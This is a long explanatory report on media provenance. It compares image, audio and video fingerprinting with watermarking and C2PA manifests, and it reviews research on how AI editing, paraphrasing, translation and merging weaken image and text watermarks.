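To test image fingerprints, Kazempourradi and colleagues registered product photographs from Amazon listings and altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways. A method succeeded only if its best match was the right original and close enough to pass a strict threshold.

| Method | Altered copies identified | Original ranked first after a crop to 70% of each side | Passes the licence rule? |
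|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, trained to find copies | 71.2% | 98% | No |
| DINOv2-S, a general image model | 61.2% | 91% | Yes |
| PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta | 49.5% | 0% | Yes |
| ISCC, the ISO standard | 42.7% | 12% | Yes |

The winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest scored highest, at 75.5%, but it too fails the licence rule. A larger version of DINOv2 scored 65.0%, the best result among methods that pass the rule.

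Compression, rescaling and changes of colour or brightness hardly affected most of the methods. Geometric changes caused the losses. PDQ and ISCC summarise the layout of the whole picture, so a crop or a 15-degree rotation changes the summary. Screenshots that show the picture as part of a larger page were worse still. The best method found the original for 18% of them, the best method that passes the licence rule found 4%, and the hashes found none. People often share pictures as screenshots, and a fingerprint of the whole image is nearly useless for tracing these to the original.

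Chromaprint, an open-source audio fingerprinting tool, matched every 5-second excerpt to its 30-second track, but it matched only 1% of tracks after their pitch was raised by two semitones. ISCC's audio code, which reduces a whole recording to a single value, matched 10% of the excerpts. For video, the longer ISCC code identified the most copies, 65.2%, but it also matched 6.8% of fresh unregistered clips, well above the 1% that Kazempourradi and colleagues had aimed for.

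C2PA manifests may publish a fingerprint, which can also leak information about the image. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails, and the thumbnails made from DINOv2-S fingerprints showed recognisable colours, layout and types of object. Scrambling the fingerprint with a secret key stopped an attacker without the key in this test, but it reduced the share of copies identified from 61.2% to 51.9%.

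None of these recovery rates apply when someone is trying to prevent recovery. An attacker who knew the method could stop DINOv2-S from recognising any picture in the test by changing each pixel by at most two grey levels, which is too little to see.

### Using both together

Kazempourradi and colleagues also watermarked the registered items and put the marked copies through the alterations from the fingerprint tests.

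| Medium and methods | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

For images, at least one of the two methods succeeds for 69% of copies. If they failed independently, the figure would be about 85%, but large crops, strong rotations and screenshots defeat both. The watermark does better under noise and added text, and the fingerprint does better when someone adds a border or tilts the picture by five degrees.

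The 92% for video overstates how well a lookup would work. Success for images and audio meant reading the exact key, but all 256 bits of a video key are rarely read correctly after compression, so the video test only required enough bits to match a key the verifier already expected. The result shows that a verifier could usually confirm a suspected match, but not that a registry could find the right clip without an expected key.

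AudioSeal is limited instead by its 16-bit key, which has only 65,536 possible values. A registry with more recordings than that cannot give each one its own key. Even among the 200 recordings registered in this test, two received the same key by chance.

These percentages depend on the mix of alterations, and the benchmark weights each alteration equally. A platform that only resizes and recompresses its uploads would lose far fewer links than the table shows, and one whose users mostly post screenshots would lose more.

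### False matches

A false match attaches someone else's manifest to an image. For watermarks, the risk depends largely on what the software counts as a detection. TrustMark's own detector reports a watermark whenever its error correction produces a valid codeword, and random bits are sometimes close enough to one for that to happen. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the detectors of four TrustMark versions on 85 unmarked images, each in its original form and after three mild alterations. Depending on the version, the detector reported a watermark at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images.

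With so few images, the exact rates are uncertain, but they are high enough to rule out some uses. A site that labelled every picture with a detectable TrustMark as AI-generated would wrongly label many ordinary photographs. A lookup can avoid most of these errors by checking whether the decoded key is in the registry. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible 61-bit keys, so if false readings are spread fairly evenly among them, they would almost never match a key in even a registry of 10 million items. When the verifier compared the same readings with an expected key, none of the unmarked images matched.

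Fingerprints have no such safeguard, because a registry has to accept approximate matches. Suppose it holds *N* items, and an unregistered picture falsely matches any one of them with an average probability *p*. The expected number of false matches for that picture is

*N* · *p*

Kazempourradi and colleagues set their main threshold for images at *p* = 10⁻⁷, or one false match in ten million comparisons. With 98,985 registered items, looking up an unregistered picture would return 0.0099 false matches on average, or about one per hundred lookups. With 10 million items, it would return one on average. Some pictures would have several false matches and others none. If the comparisons were independent, about 63% of unregistered pictures would have at least one.

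Even the smaller registry could mislead people, because most pictures they look up may not be in it. Suppose a browser extension checks 1,000 pictures, of which two are altered copies of registered ones. At DINOv2's best rate of 65%, it would find 1.3 of the two on average. The other 998 would produce about ten false matches, so most of the manifests it displayed would belong to some other picture.

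A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also finds fewer copies. To keep false matches at one per hundred lookups with 10 million items, *p* would have to be 10⁻⁹, but the benchmark could only measure rates down to 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁸, DINOv2-S identified 57.1% of copies, down from 61.2%. ISCC's standard 64-bit code identified none, because it is too short to allow so strict a threshold.

This is harder in real collections because they contain near-copies. Amazon's catalogue, for example, has the same artwork on cases for different phones and the same ring with different stones. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed such near-copies before their main test. With the near-copies left in and the threshold set so that 1% of unregistered pictures matched, no image method in the comparison identified more than 24% of altered copies. A second check, which aligned details of the two pictures, did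 not improve detection at the same rate of false matches because near-copies also align well. They advise treating a match as a pointer to possible manifests and, if the registry is meant to identify designs, grouping variants of a design under one entry. A news archive with twenty frames of the same handshake would face a similar problem.

### Watermarking and colour conversion can break the link

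When a publisher uses both methods, the watermark can prevent the fingerprint from matching. Embedding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC codes of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched their unmarked originals. The figure was 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 0.3% with PDQ.

Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the ISCC result to a step that trims plain borders before computing the code, which makes ISCC very good at recognising a picture after someone adds a border. But many product photographs have a white background, and a faint watermark in the white can change where the trimming stops, so the code is computed from a shifted picture. ISCC identified 19% of altered marked copies when the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, and 47% when it held fingerprints of the marked versions. Publishers can avoid this loss by embedding the watermark before computing the fingerprint.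 The hard binding also has to come after the watermark.

The computer that reads a watermark can also affect the result. Video files usually store brightness and colour separately (a format called YUV), but watermark detectors often expect red, green and blue values (RGB). Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded 12 watermarked videos and one image on a machine with an x86 processor and on an Apple laptop with an ARM processor. The two machines extracted identical YUV frames from every video but converted them to slightly different RGB values, even though both used the same version of the same software library. For two of the videos, the difference flipped one or two of the 256 watermark bits.

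When both machines received the same RGB values, their detectors agreed almost perfectly, so the colour conversion caused the disagreement. Two flipped bits would not fail an expected-payload test, but an exact lookup without error correction could find the manifest on one machine and miss it on the other, with no explanation for the user. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend using one fully specified conversion everywhere or running the detector directly on YUV.

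Some older fingerprints have the same weakness. One of them, the Marr–Hildreth hash, gave different codes for the same image file on the two machines in 89% of cases. For 23 of 200 files, the two codes differed too much to count as a match. PDQ and ISCC gave identical codes on both machines.

### When an editor regenerates the picture

Many people now edit photographs by typing an instruction, such as "make it evening". The software is often a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. To edit a picture, it typically adds random noise and then removes it, guided by the instruction. The result may look like the old photograph with different lighting, but the model has regenerated the fine detail.

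Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, explain why this is bad for watermarks. If *z* is the picture in the model's internal form and *ε* is random noise, the model works from the mixture

√*a* · *z* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for stronger edits. If *w* measures how strong the watermark is in *z*, the ratio of watermark to noise in the mixture is

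*a* · *w* / (1 − *a*)

A light edit with *a* = 0.9 gives 9*w*, while a heavy one with *a* = 0.1 gives *w*/9, which is 81 times weaker. The watermark is made faint so that nobody sees it, and a heavy edit leaves it too weak to stand out from the noise. Large shapes stand out much better, and the model can fill in the rest using patterns it learned from other pictures, but it has no information about the hidden key. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as treating the leftover mark as unnatural and removing it, although the user only wanted a nicer picture.

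JPEG compression stores a coarser version of the same picture, so some of the watermark remains, and developers can train a decoder on compressed examples to read it. An editor that generates new detail, by contrast, doesn't need to reproduce the old watermark. However, the values in the results tables of both papers on this mechanism are hypothetical, so they can't show how often ordinary edits destroy a watermark.

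*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with FLUX.1 Kontext, which generates the edited picture from noise while using the original as a reference. The paper tested three watermarks (VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark) that remained detectable after JPEG compression or blurring.

| Pictures and edits | Watermarks still detected |
|---|---|
| Bedrooms, changed to another type of scene | 16–24% |
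| Churches, changed to another type of scene | 34–42% |
| Everyday photographs, with new lighting, styles or small additions | 61–75% |

These figures overstate how well a lookup would work. Wu and colleagues counted a 100-bit watermark as detected if 63 bits matched the expected message, which may be enough to confirm a suspected match but is far too few to read an unknown key. The results also depend on the editing tool. With an older one, DiffusionCLIP, the same three watermarks remained detectable in at least 95% of cases.

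Perhaps a better decoder could still find the mark in the edited pictures. Wu and colleagues retrained the decoders for VINE and TrustMark on up to 3,200 edited bedroom pictures, and detection stayed within five percentage points of the original rate. The decoders memorised the training pictures and learned nothing that carried over to new ones. This suggests that the edit had destroyed most of the information, in which case no decoder can help. For a random message of *B* bits, if the edited picture retains *I* bits of information about it, the chance of misreading the message is at least

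1 − (*I* + 1) / *B*

For example, if only 20 bits of information about a 100-bit message remain, even a perfect decoder will get at least part of the message wrong at least 79% of the time. Retraining the decoder failed, and eight times as much training data made no difference. This suggests that the information is gone but does not prove it, since a different decoder might do better.

Wu and colleagues therefore changed the editor with SafeMark, a method that trains it to keep the watermark readable while staying close to its usual result. For FLUX.1 Kontext, they adjusted only the last six of its 28 steps, when the layout of the picture is already fixed. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. After editing, unmarked pictures almost never seemed to have a watermark, and pictures with new random messages kept those messages. This suggests that the high detection rate did not come from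 a shortcut, such as adding the training message to every picture.

SafeMark depends on the company that runs the editor, which gains little from preserving other people's watermarks. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate version for each watermark they tested, and C2PA lists 44. If the method works and a user edits a picture of a parish church into a gothic cathedral, the key will lead to the manifest of the original church picture.

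Some watermarks survive editing. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight that don't add a faint layer to finished pixels. Most of them instead put a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture, and the detector estimates that noise by running the process backwards. After editing with five ordinary text-guided editors at moderate settings, seven of the eight watermarks remained detectable in 98.6% to 100% of the pictures. The eighth, Tree-Ring, remained detectable in 63% to 80%. It was also one of the weaker methods in the JPEG tests by Guo and colleagues.

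AI editing therefore does not remove every kind of watermark. The two studies used different editors and settings, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the watermarks and how much from milder edits. Watermarks in the starting noise mainly suit pictures that a model generates. One of the eight can be added to an existing photograph, but a camera maker or news agency would have far fewer options than an AI company.

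High detection rates can also hide gradual damage. Lee and Cho measured how far apart the detector's scores for marked and unmarked pictures were:

*d′* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(½(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²))

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average scores for marked and unmarked pictures, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ measure how widely the scores vary. After one edit, the six watermarks for which this measure was informative kept only 56% to 70% of their original separation, although most were still detectable almost every time. After five edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%. Five of the other watermarks were still detected 100% of the time, but the separation had shrunk for four of them. Someone who tests a watermark after a single edit may therefore see a perfect detection rate and not realise how few more edits the watermark can survive.

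## Media records that survive but give a false history

A picture can lose its manifest on a newspaper's server, pass through an ordinary editing program and get a new manifest that passes every check. The new signature identifies the signer and shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. It doesn't show that the history is complete, because the editing program had no record of what happened before the old manifest was lost. C2PA doesn't promise a complete history. Its specification bases trust on the signer's identity, and its guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

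### How an edit can cut off the history

Suppose a designer opens an AI-generated illustration, brightens it by hand and exports the result. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper for developers, the new manifest should start with an "opened" action that links to the original illustration, followed by an "edited" action with the source type "humanEdits". Only the older manifest, which stays in the manifest store, records that an AI model made the picture. A platform that reads just the newest manifest will find human edits but no record that AI made the picture, even though every program has followed the rules.

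Suppose a content management system strips the C2PA manifest from an illustration before a designer opens it. The editing program can still record "opened" and "edited" in a new manifest and link to the original, which no longer has one. Validators report the missing history with the code "ingredient.unknownProvenance", which C2PA classes as information, not as a failure. The signature and hash both pass. Every statement in the new manifest is true, but most people would be misled because they would take it for the whole history.

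An editing program that knows the original came from an AI model, perhaps because it called the model itself, can record that fact in its link to the original. C2PA suggests the same method for programs that shorten a long history. A newspaper that deletes older manifests to protect a source could therefore keep the statement that AI made part of the picture. But the field for this is optional, and a program can't fill it in for a file that arrives with no information about its origin.

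Copying and pasting an image can also remove its editing history. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) describes a test using Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that adds AI-generated content to pictures. When the magazine pasted an edited picture into a new document and saved it, Instagram did not label the result as AI. PetaPixel offered this as a workaround for annoyed photographers, but designers routinely paste pictures into new documents for other reasons.

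### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An AI generator's watermark may remain in a picture's pixels after its manifest no longer records that AI generated it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts pictures by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark.

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
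|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | No evidence either way | Only the watermark indicates AI origin |
| **Valid manifest** | Only the manifest describes the origin | Both agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't |

They call a picture with conflicting records an "authenticated fake". To produce some, they generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and used them to make seven sets of 500. One set had neither a watermark nor a manifest. The other six had a PixelSeal watermark:

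- one had no manifest;
- one had an honest manifest, with a "created" action and an AI source type;
- one had a misleading manifest, with an "edited" action by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and no source type;
- three had the misleading manifest, added after JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot.

Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one watermarked image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site displayed the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning in either case was that the site did not recognise the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves.

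The joint audit checks both the manifest and the watermark. It counts a watermark as present if the decoder gets more than 75% of the 256 bits right, and it reports a conflict if an image has a watermark and a valid manifest that lacks the AI source type. The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly.

This perfect score is weak evidence of error rates outside the experiment, because Nemecek and colleagues built each image to fit a category, knew the watermark's message and controlled the signing. The decoder got about 50% of the bits right on unmarked images and at least 90% on every marked one, so a threshold of 75% separated them easily. The test showed that the audit's logic works when both signals are clear.

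The experiment didn't include any pictures that had a valid manifest but lacked an AI watermark, as an authentic photograph from a signing camera normally would. It therefore couldn't measure how often the audit would wrongly flag real photographs. Some of these errors are easy to predict. A news agency may watermark a real photograph so that others can recover its manifest, and the audit would have to distinguish that watermark from one that indicates AI. The audit also accepts only one source type as disclosure, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which C2PA defines as media made entirely by an AI model. A photograph retouched with AI should instead be labeled "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". If the retouching tool also adds an AI watermark, the audit as described would report a correctly labeled file as a fake. Developers could fix both problems, but they would need to test the audit on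 real photographs to find others.

Some AI editing tools destroy the watermark. The misleading manifest is then the only evidence left, and the picture looks like an authentic photograph. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a conflict between the manifest and the watermark, because even a joint audit of the two can't detect it.

The paper's claim that C2PA permits a signer to leave out the AI origin is only partly right. C2PA requires a standard manifest to include a "created" or "opened" action, and its guidance for implementers requires a source type when the creation process includes content. The misleading manifest printed in the paper has only an "edited" action, so a strict validator could reject it. But enforcing the rule would not solve the problem, because a manifest that records opening a file of unknown provenance and then editing it complies with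 the rule and still omits the AI origin.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require programs to look for a watermark before signing. This would catch the problem while the person who made the edit could still correct the manifest. However, a program would need a working detector for every watermark a file might contain, and some companies don't release their detectors.

### Real photographs labelled as AI

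An accurate manifest can also lead people to believe that a real photograph is fake. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could discredit genuine evidence by using an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a camera photograph. The new manifest correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a website that reduces this to "AI-generated" misleads viewers. Honest photographers can trigger the same false label by accident, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

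In 2024, Instagram put its "Made with AI" label on a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower. PetaPixel reported that the photographer had used Photoshop to remove a speck of dust. *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), a PetaPixel opinion piece, objected that the label depended on which tool was used. Removing a trash can with Generative Fill triggered it, but removing the same trash can with the older Content-Aware Fill did not. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported that Meta announced a change to the label that September, by then called "AI info", to better reflect how much AI a creator had used.

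Similar complaints returned in September 2026. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises a report on them in The Verge. Users said that Instagram had put its "AI Content" label on pictures edited with ordinary tools such as Canva's background remover, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. Nobody outside Meta has established the cause. Instagram may have misread metadata, but a detection model that analyses only pixels could make the same mistake, so these reports can't show that a provenance record was at fault.

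C2PA's source types are easy to misread because they don't indicate how much an edit matters. Removing a speck of dust and replacing a face can both count as "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". The white paper's examples are also not entirely consistent. In one, an AI program enhances an existing picture, but the enhancement step has the source type for media made entirely by AI. A platform that searches the manifest for this value without checking which step it belongs to would label the whole picture as AI-made.

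C2PA also recommends recording the edited region, so that a website can outline it on the picture. In one example, AI removes a tree and the record gives the size and position of the rectangle that was edited. A viewer could then see that the edit did not touch the people in the foreground. However, programs may omit the region, and some editing tools don't work in clearly defined regions.

Resizing a picture can make the recorded location of an AI edit wrong. If a website halves the picture's width and height and signs the new version, the older manifest still contains the old pixel coordinates. A program that draws those coordinates on the smaller picture will outline the wrong place and cover less than a fifth of the AI-edited area. C2PA notes that percentages avoid this problem, but its tree example uses pixels.

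Mistakes like these are about to harm creators more. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that on December 2, 2026, Meta announced it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content. The company says that minimally edited images don't need a label. If Meta flags a post, its creator can either declare that AI made it or request a review. A photographer flagged by mistake could therefore restore a picture's reach by falsely declaring that AI made it.

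### Works made from several parts

Many pictures and videos are neither entirely real nor entirely AI-generated. A designer might combine a photograph, an AI-generated car, a client's logo and hand-drawn lettering in one poster. Young and colleagues expect such mixtures to become the majority of media.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, a conceptual paper without experiments, describe the making of such a work as a network of steps. Each step *v* produces an item

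*Y*ᵥ = *F*ᵥ(inputs from earlier steps, *Z*ᵥ)

where *F*ᵥ is the operation, such as generating, drawing or exporting, and *Z*ᵥ covers other inputs and any randomness. The program that carries out step *v* can vouch for its own operation and for the files it received. It has no view of how anyone made those files, so it depends on the records that arrive with them.

Under C2PA, when an editing program adds the car to the poster, it should record a "placed" action, link to the car's file, validate any manifest in that file and store the result. If the file has no manifest but the program has information showing that the car is AI-generated, the program can declare the source type itself. The poster's history is then as complete as the records of its parts. If a poster has six parts, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving with its full record, the chance that its history is complete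 is only about 26% (0.8⁶).

Watermarks can also mislead in mixed works, because they may come from only a small part of the work. Gao and colleagues give the example of an animation that retains the watermark of an AI-generated texture, even though most of the animation was made separately. A detector that reports "AI watermark found" would correctly describe the texture but not the animation as a whole. A rendering service might also watermark a video it produced from code that a person wrote. That watermark shows that the service processed the video, but not who wrote the code.

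A language model can write a program that draws a chart or an animation, and the viewer may receive only the finished pixels. If someone checks only for an image generator's watermark, the result will appear to involve no AI. Gao and colleagues therefore want verifiers to be able to abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the question. A platform would then use a label such as "contains an AI-generated part, rest unknown", which fits the evidence much better than "AI".

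### Dates, locations and conflicting validators

Even the steps that a manifest records can have wrong details. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, found several ways this can happen.

Changes to parts of the file that the hard binding skips can leave a surviving record with a false history. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put a photograph's GPS location in such a part. Researchers deliberately changed the location, and a validator certified under C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false one without detecting the change. A photo organiser that corrects or blurs coordinates could have the same effect.

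Someone can also replace a picture's trusted time-stamp without detection, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. Trusted services normally stamp the current time, so a replacement would tend to make an old picture look newer. A later date on a photograph of a riot could change what viewers think it shows.

Validators can also give conflicting results for the same file. Golaszewski and colleagues found images that one tool accepted and another rejected, and tools that differed on whether AI had made a picture. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate, but Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

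Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. They recommend protecting the entire file, binding time-stamps securely and requiring validators to agree. These changes would make recorded dates and locations more reliable, but they would not restore steps missing from a file's history, so the brightened illustration would still pass every check with no record of its AI origin.

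C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 (April) addresses none of their concerns.

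## Watermarks in AI-written text after editing

Copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the file's metadata behind, so a signed manifest does little to show where text came from. Some AI companies instead hide a watermark in the choice of words, which remains even if someone retypes the text from a screenshot. But changing the words weakens the watermark, and people routinely edit, translate and combine chatbot output.

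### The green list

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the field's founding method, which uses a secret key to bias this draw.

1. The software combines the key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
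2. The generator picks a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for this step.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, and the model draws as usual.

The boost makes the model more likely to choose a green word when several words would fit, but the model still picks "Obama" after "Barack", green or not, because no other word fits. The green list changes at every step, so the text doesn't consistently favour particular words that readers could notice.

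The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds each list, counts the number *G* of green tokens among the *T* tokens in the text, and computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Text written without the key should have about γ*T* green tokens, and *z* is how many standard deviations the count is above that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when *z* is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of unedited 200-token passages from a small model.

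For example, in a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone would make about 50 tokens green, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If 100 are green, *z* is about 8.2, which is too high to plausibly attribute to chance.

### How editing lowers the score

Suppose that *m* tokens still carry the mark after editing and that the final text has *N* tokens. If half of the marked tokens are green, as in the example, then on average

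*z* ≈ 0.58 · *m* / √*N*

Editing can reduce *m*, increase *N* or do both.

| What happens to the 200 marked tokens | Green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 of 200 | 8.2 |
| An editor changes one token | At least 98 of 200 | At least 7.8 |
| An editor replaces half at random, and the detector scores each token alone | About 75 of 200 | 4.1 |
| The same, but each score also depends on the preceding token | About 62 of 200 | 2.0 |
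| Someone quotes only 50 of them | About 25 of 50 | 4.1 |
| Someone pastes them all into a 2,000-token document | About 550 of 2,000 | 2.6 |

The two rows for half-replaced text differ because of how the software chooses the list. With one fixed list, all 100 remaining tokens count. With a list that depends on the preceding token, a token counts only if the one before it also survived, and random replacement leaves just a quarter of the pairs intact. Real editors tend to rewrite whole phrases and leave others alone, which preserves more pairs, so the typical result should lie between 2.0 and 4.1. A fixed list withstands editing better, but outsiders can work it out more easily.

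The one-token row shows how a text watermark can become a stale record. If an editor changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a model's summary of a drug trial, the score barely changes, and the detector still attributes the sentence to a model that wrote the opposite.

### What Google and Anthropic use

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, a different method that Google has used to watermark Gemini's text since 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. It gives each a value computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, then runs a knockout tournament in which higher values win. In the configuration that providers report using, the watermark does not change the probability of any single answer. The detector averages the values over the whole text, so replaced and added words dilute the signal much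 as they dilute *z*.

Claude uses a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's marking duty but applies it worldwide. All models launched since August 2, 2026 have the watermark, and many older ones now do too, according to the company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI has focused its marking on images and audio, Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

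Claude's watermark can fail before anyone edits the text. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, or either of two related settings. Developers adjust these settings for ordinary reasons, and they couldn't tell from the text that the watermark was gone. Most readers couldn't check either, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, news organisations, researchers and a few other groups. Claude also attaches C2PA manifests to some of the files it creates, which are as easy to lose as any other manifest.

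Nemecek and colleagues could not test either company's live system, so they ran Google's open-source code on two open models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in 39% of unedited 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of unedited 400-token ones. It did barely better than guessing on computer code, where a model has few free choices. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Google also supplies a trained detector that may do better than the simple average used in these tests, but many passages evidently carry little signal even before editing.

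### Copy-editing

Light editing does little harm to watermark detection. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted 15% of the words in watermarked texts, or inserted 15% extra tokens at random, and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). The AUC stayed at 0.9987 or above for SynthID and above 0.95 for the green list.

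An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to catching only half of the marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width. *ByteMark* warns that a high AUC after editing does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text. Publishers that expect edited text should therefore set the threshold using edited text.

A watermark can survive heavy rewriting by hand if the text is long enough. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, asked 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked passages to remove the watermark, and offered prizes to the best. The detector still found the watermark, but needed about 800 tokens of text on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers reuse names, long words and stock phrases, which preserves some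 of the watermark. An editor who isn't trying to remove it should leave more of it intact. However, the students were editing a green-list watermark, so the result may not apply to other kinds, and most emails are shorter than 800 tokens.

### A second model rewrites the text

Many people paste one chatbot's draft into another and ask for a better version. In the same 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote 600-token passages in about 300 tokens, and the AUC stayed above 0.9. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported much worse results by counting detections at a fixed threshold. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from every green-list text in which the detector had first found one, and from 58 of 59 SynthID texts.

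These findings conflict less than they appear to. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 30% at 1% false positives. The watermarks in the 2026 test were also weak from the start, since the detector found SynthID in only 20% of the texts before any paraphrase. Its false-positive rate was 5.4%, and one of the texts it wrongly flagged was a standard typing-test sentence. I would not base an accusation on such a detector, but the result is weaker evidence about long texts with a strong watermark.

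Repeated paraphrasing weakens a watermark more than a single paraphrase does. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three watermarks that a model adds by following a rule in its instructions. One paraphrase cut the detection AUC from at least 0.993 to between 0.87 and 0.90, and three in a row cut it to between 0.80 and 0.87.

Better detectors can recover part of the loss. *TTMark* (2026) links the watermark to pairs of tokens and lets the detector search for places where the original pairs still line up. After GPT-5 mini had rephrased 30% of each passage, the method raised SynthID-Text's detection rate by 13.3 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

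If a second model rewrites the text and has its own watermark, the new version will carry that watermark. Each company has its own keys, and there is no shared detector, so someone who checks with only the first company may learn nothing. Checking with only the second will show that its model handled the text, but not that another model wrote the first draft.

### Translation and summaries

Translation replaces every word, so it removes nearly all of a watermark that depends on exact tokens. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites a 2025 result in which SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. An article written by Claude may therefore pass as human if someone translates it with an unmarked tool. If the translator is a watermarked model, it adds a new mark. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because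 Claude chooses every word. A chapter written by a novelist thus carries a full AI watermark after Claude translates it.

Translating a text into another language and back damages a watermark less, because many of the original words reappear. For the three instruction-based watermarks, the AUC was still between 0.93 and 0.98 after translation into French and back.

Some researchers instead tie the key to the meaning of the preceding text, which translation should preserve. *SimKey* (2025) found that watermarks keyed this way survived translation into another language and back better than those keyed to exact tokens. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) compared several meaning-based methods after translation into German and French, and its own performed best. These methods need an extra model to compute the meaning, which makes them harder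 to run in a large service. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) found that detection differs greatly between languages even without translation. The differences were mostly between language families, and the pattern varied from one watermark to another.

Summarizing weakens a watermark by shortening the text and, usually, by rephrasing what remains. Quoting a quarter of the sentences word for word would halve *z*, as in the table, and a summary in new words would lower it further. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* reports that when a model summarized each text and then expanded the summary, the AUC fell to 0.887, 0.757 and 0.597 for the three watermarks. The last of these is close to guessing, although the expanded text was as long as the original.

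### Merged drafts

A report often combines one AI-written section with several that people wrote. In the worked example, pasting 200 marked tokens into a 2,000-token document reduced *z* from 8.2 to 2.6, although the marked passage was unchanged. A detector can still find the passage by testing parts of the document separately. A 2,000-token document has about two million possible spans, but even after allowing for that many tests, the chance that any unmarked span would score as high as this passage is below one in ten million.

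*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta, compares testing a whole document for the watermark with searching it for marked regions. The tests used 400-token watermarked AI answers placed inside Wikipedia text. Whole-document testing no longer gave a significant result (*p* = 0.01) once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Searching for marked regions still detected the watermark at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was marked, with a *p*-value below one in 10,000.

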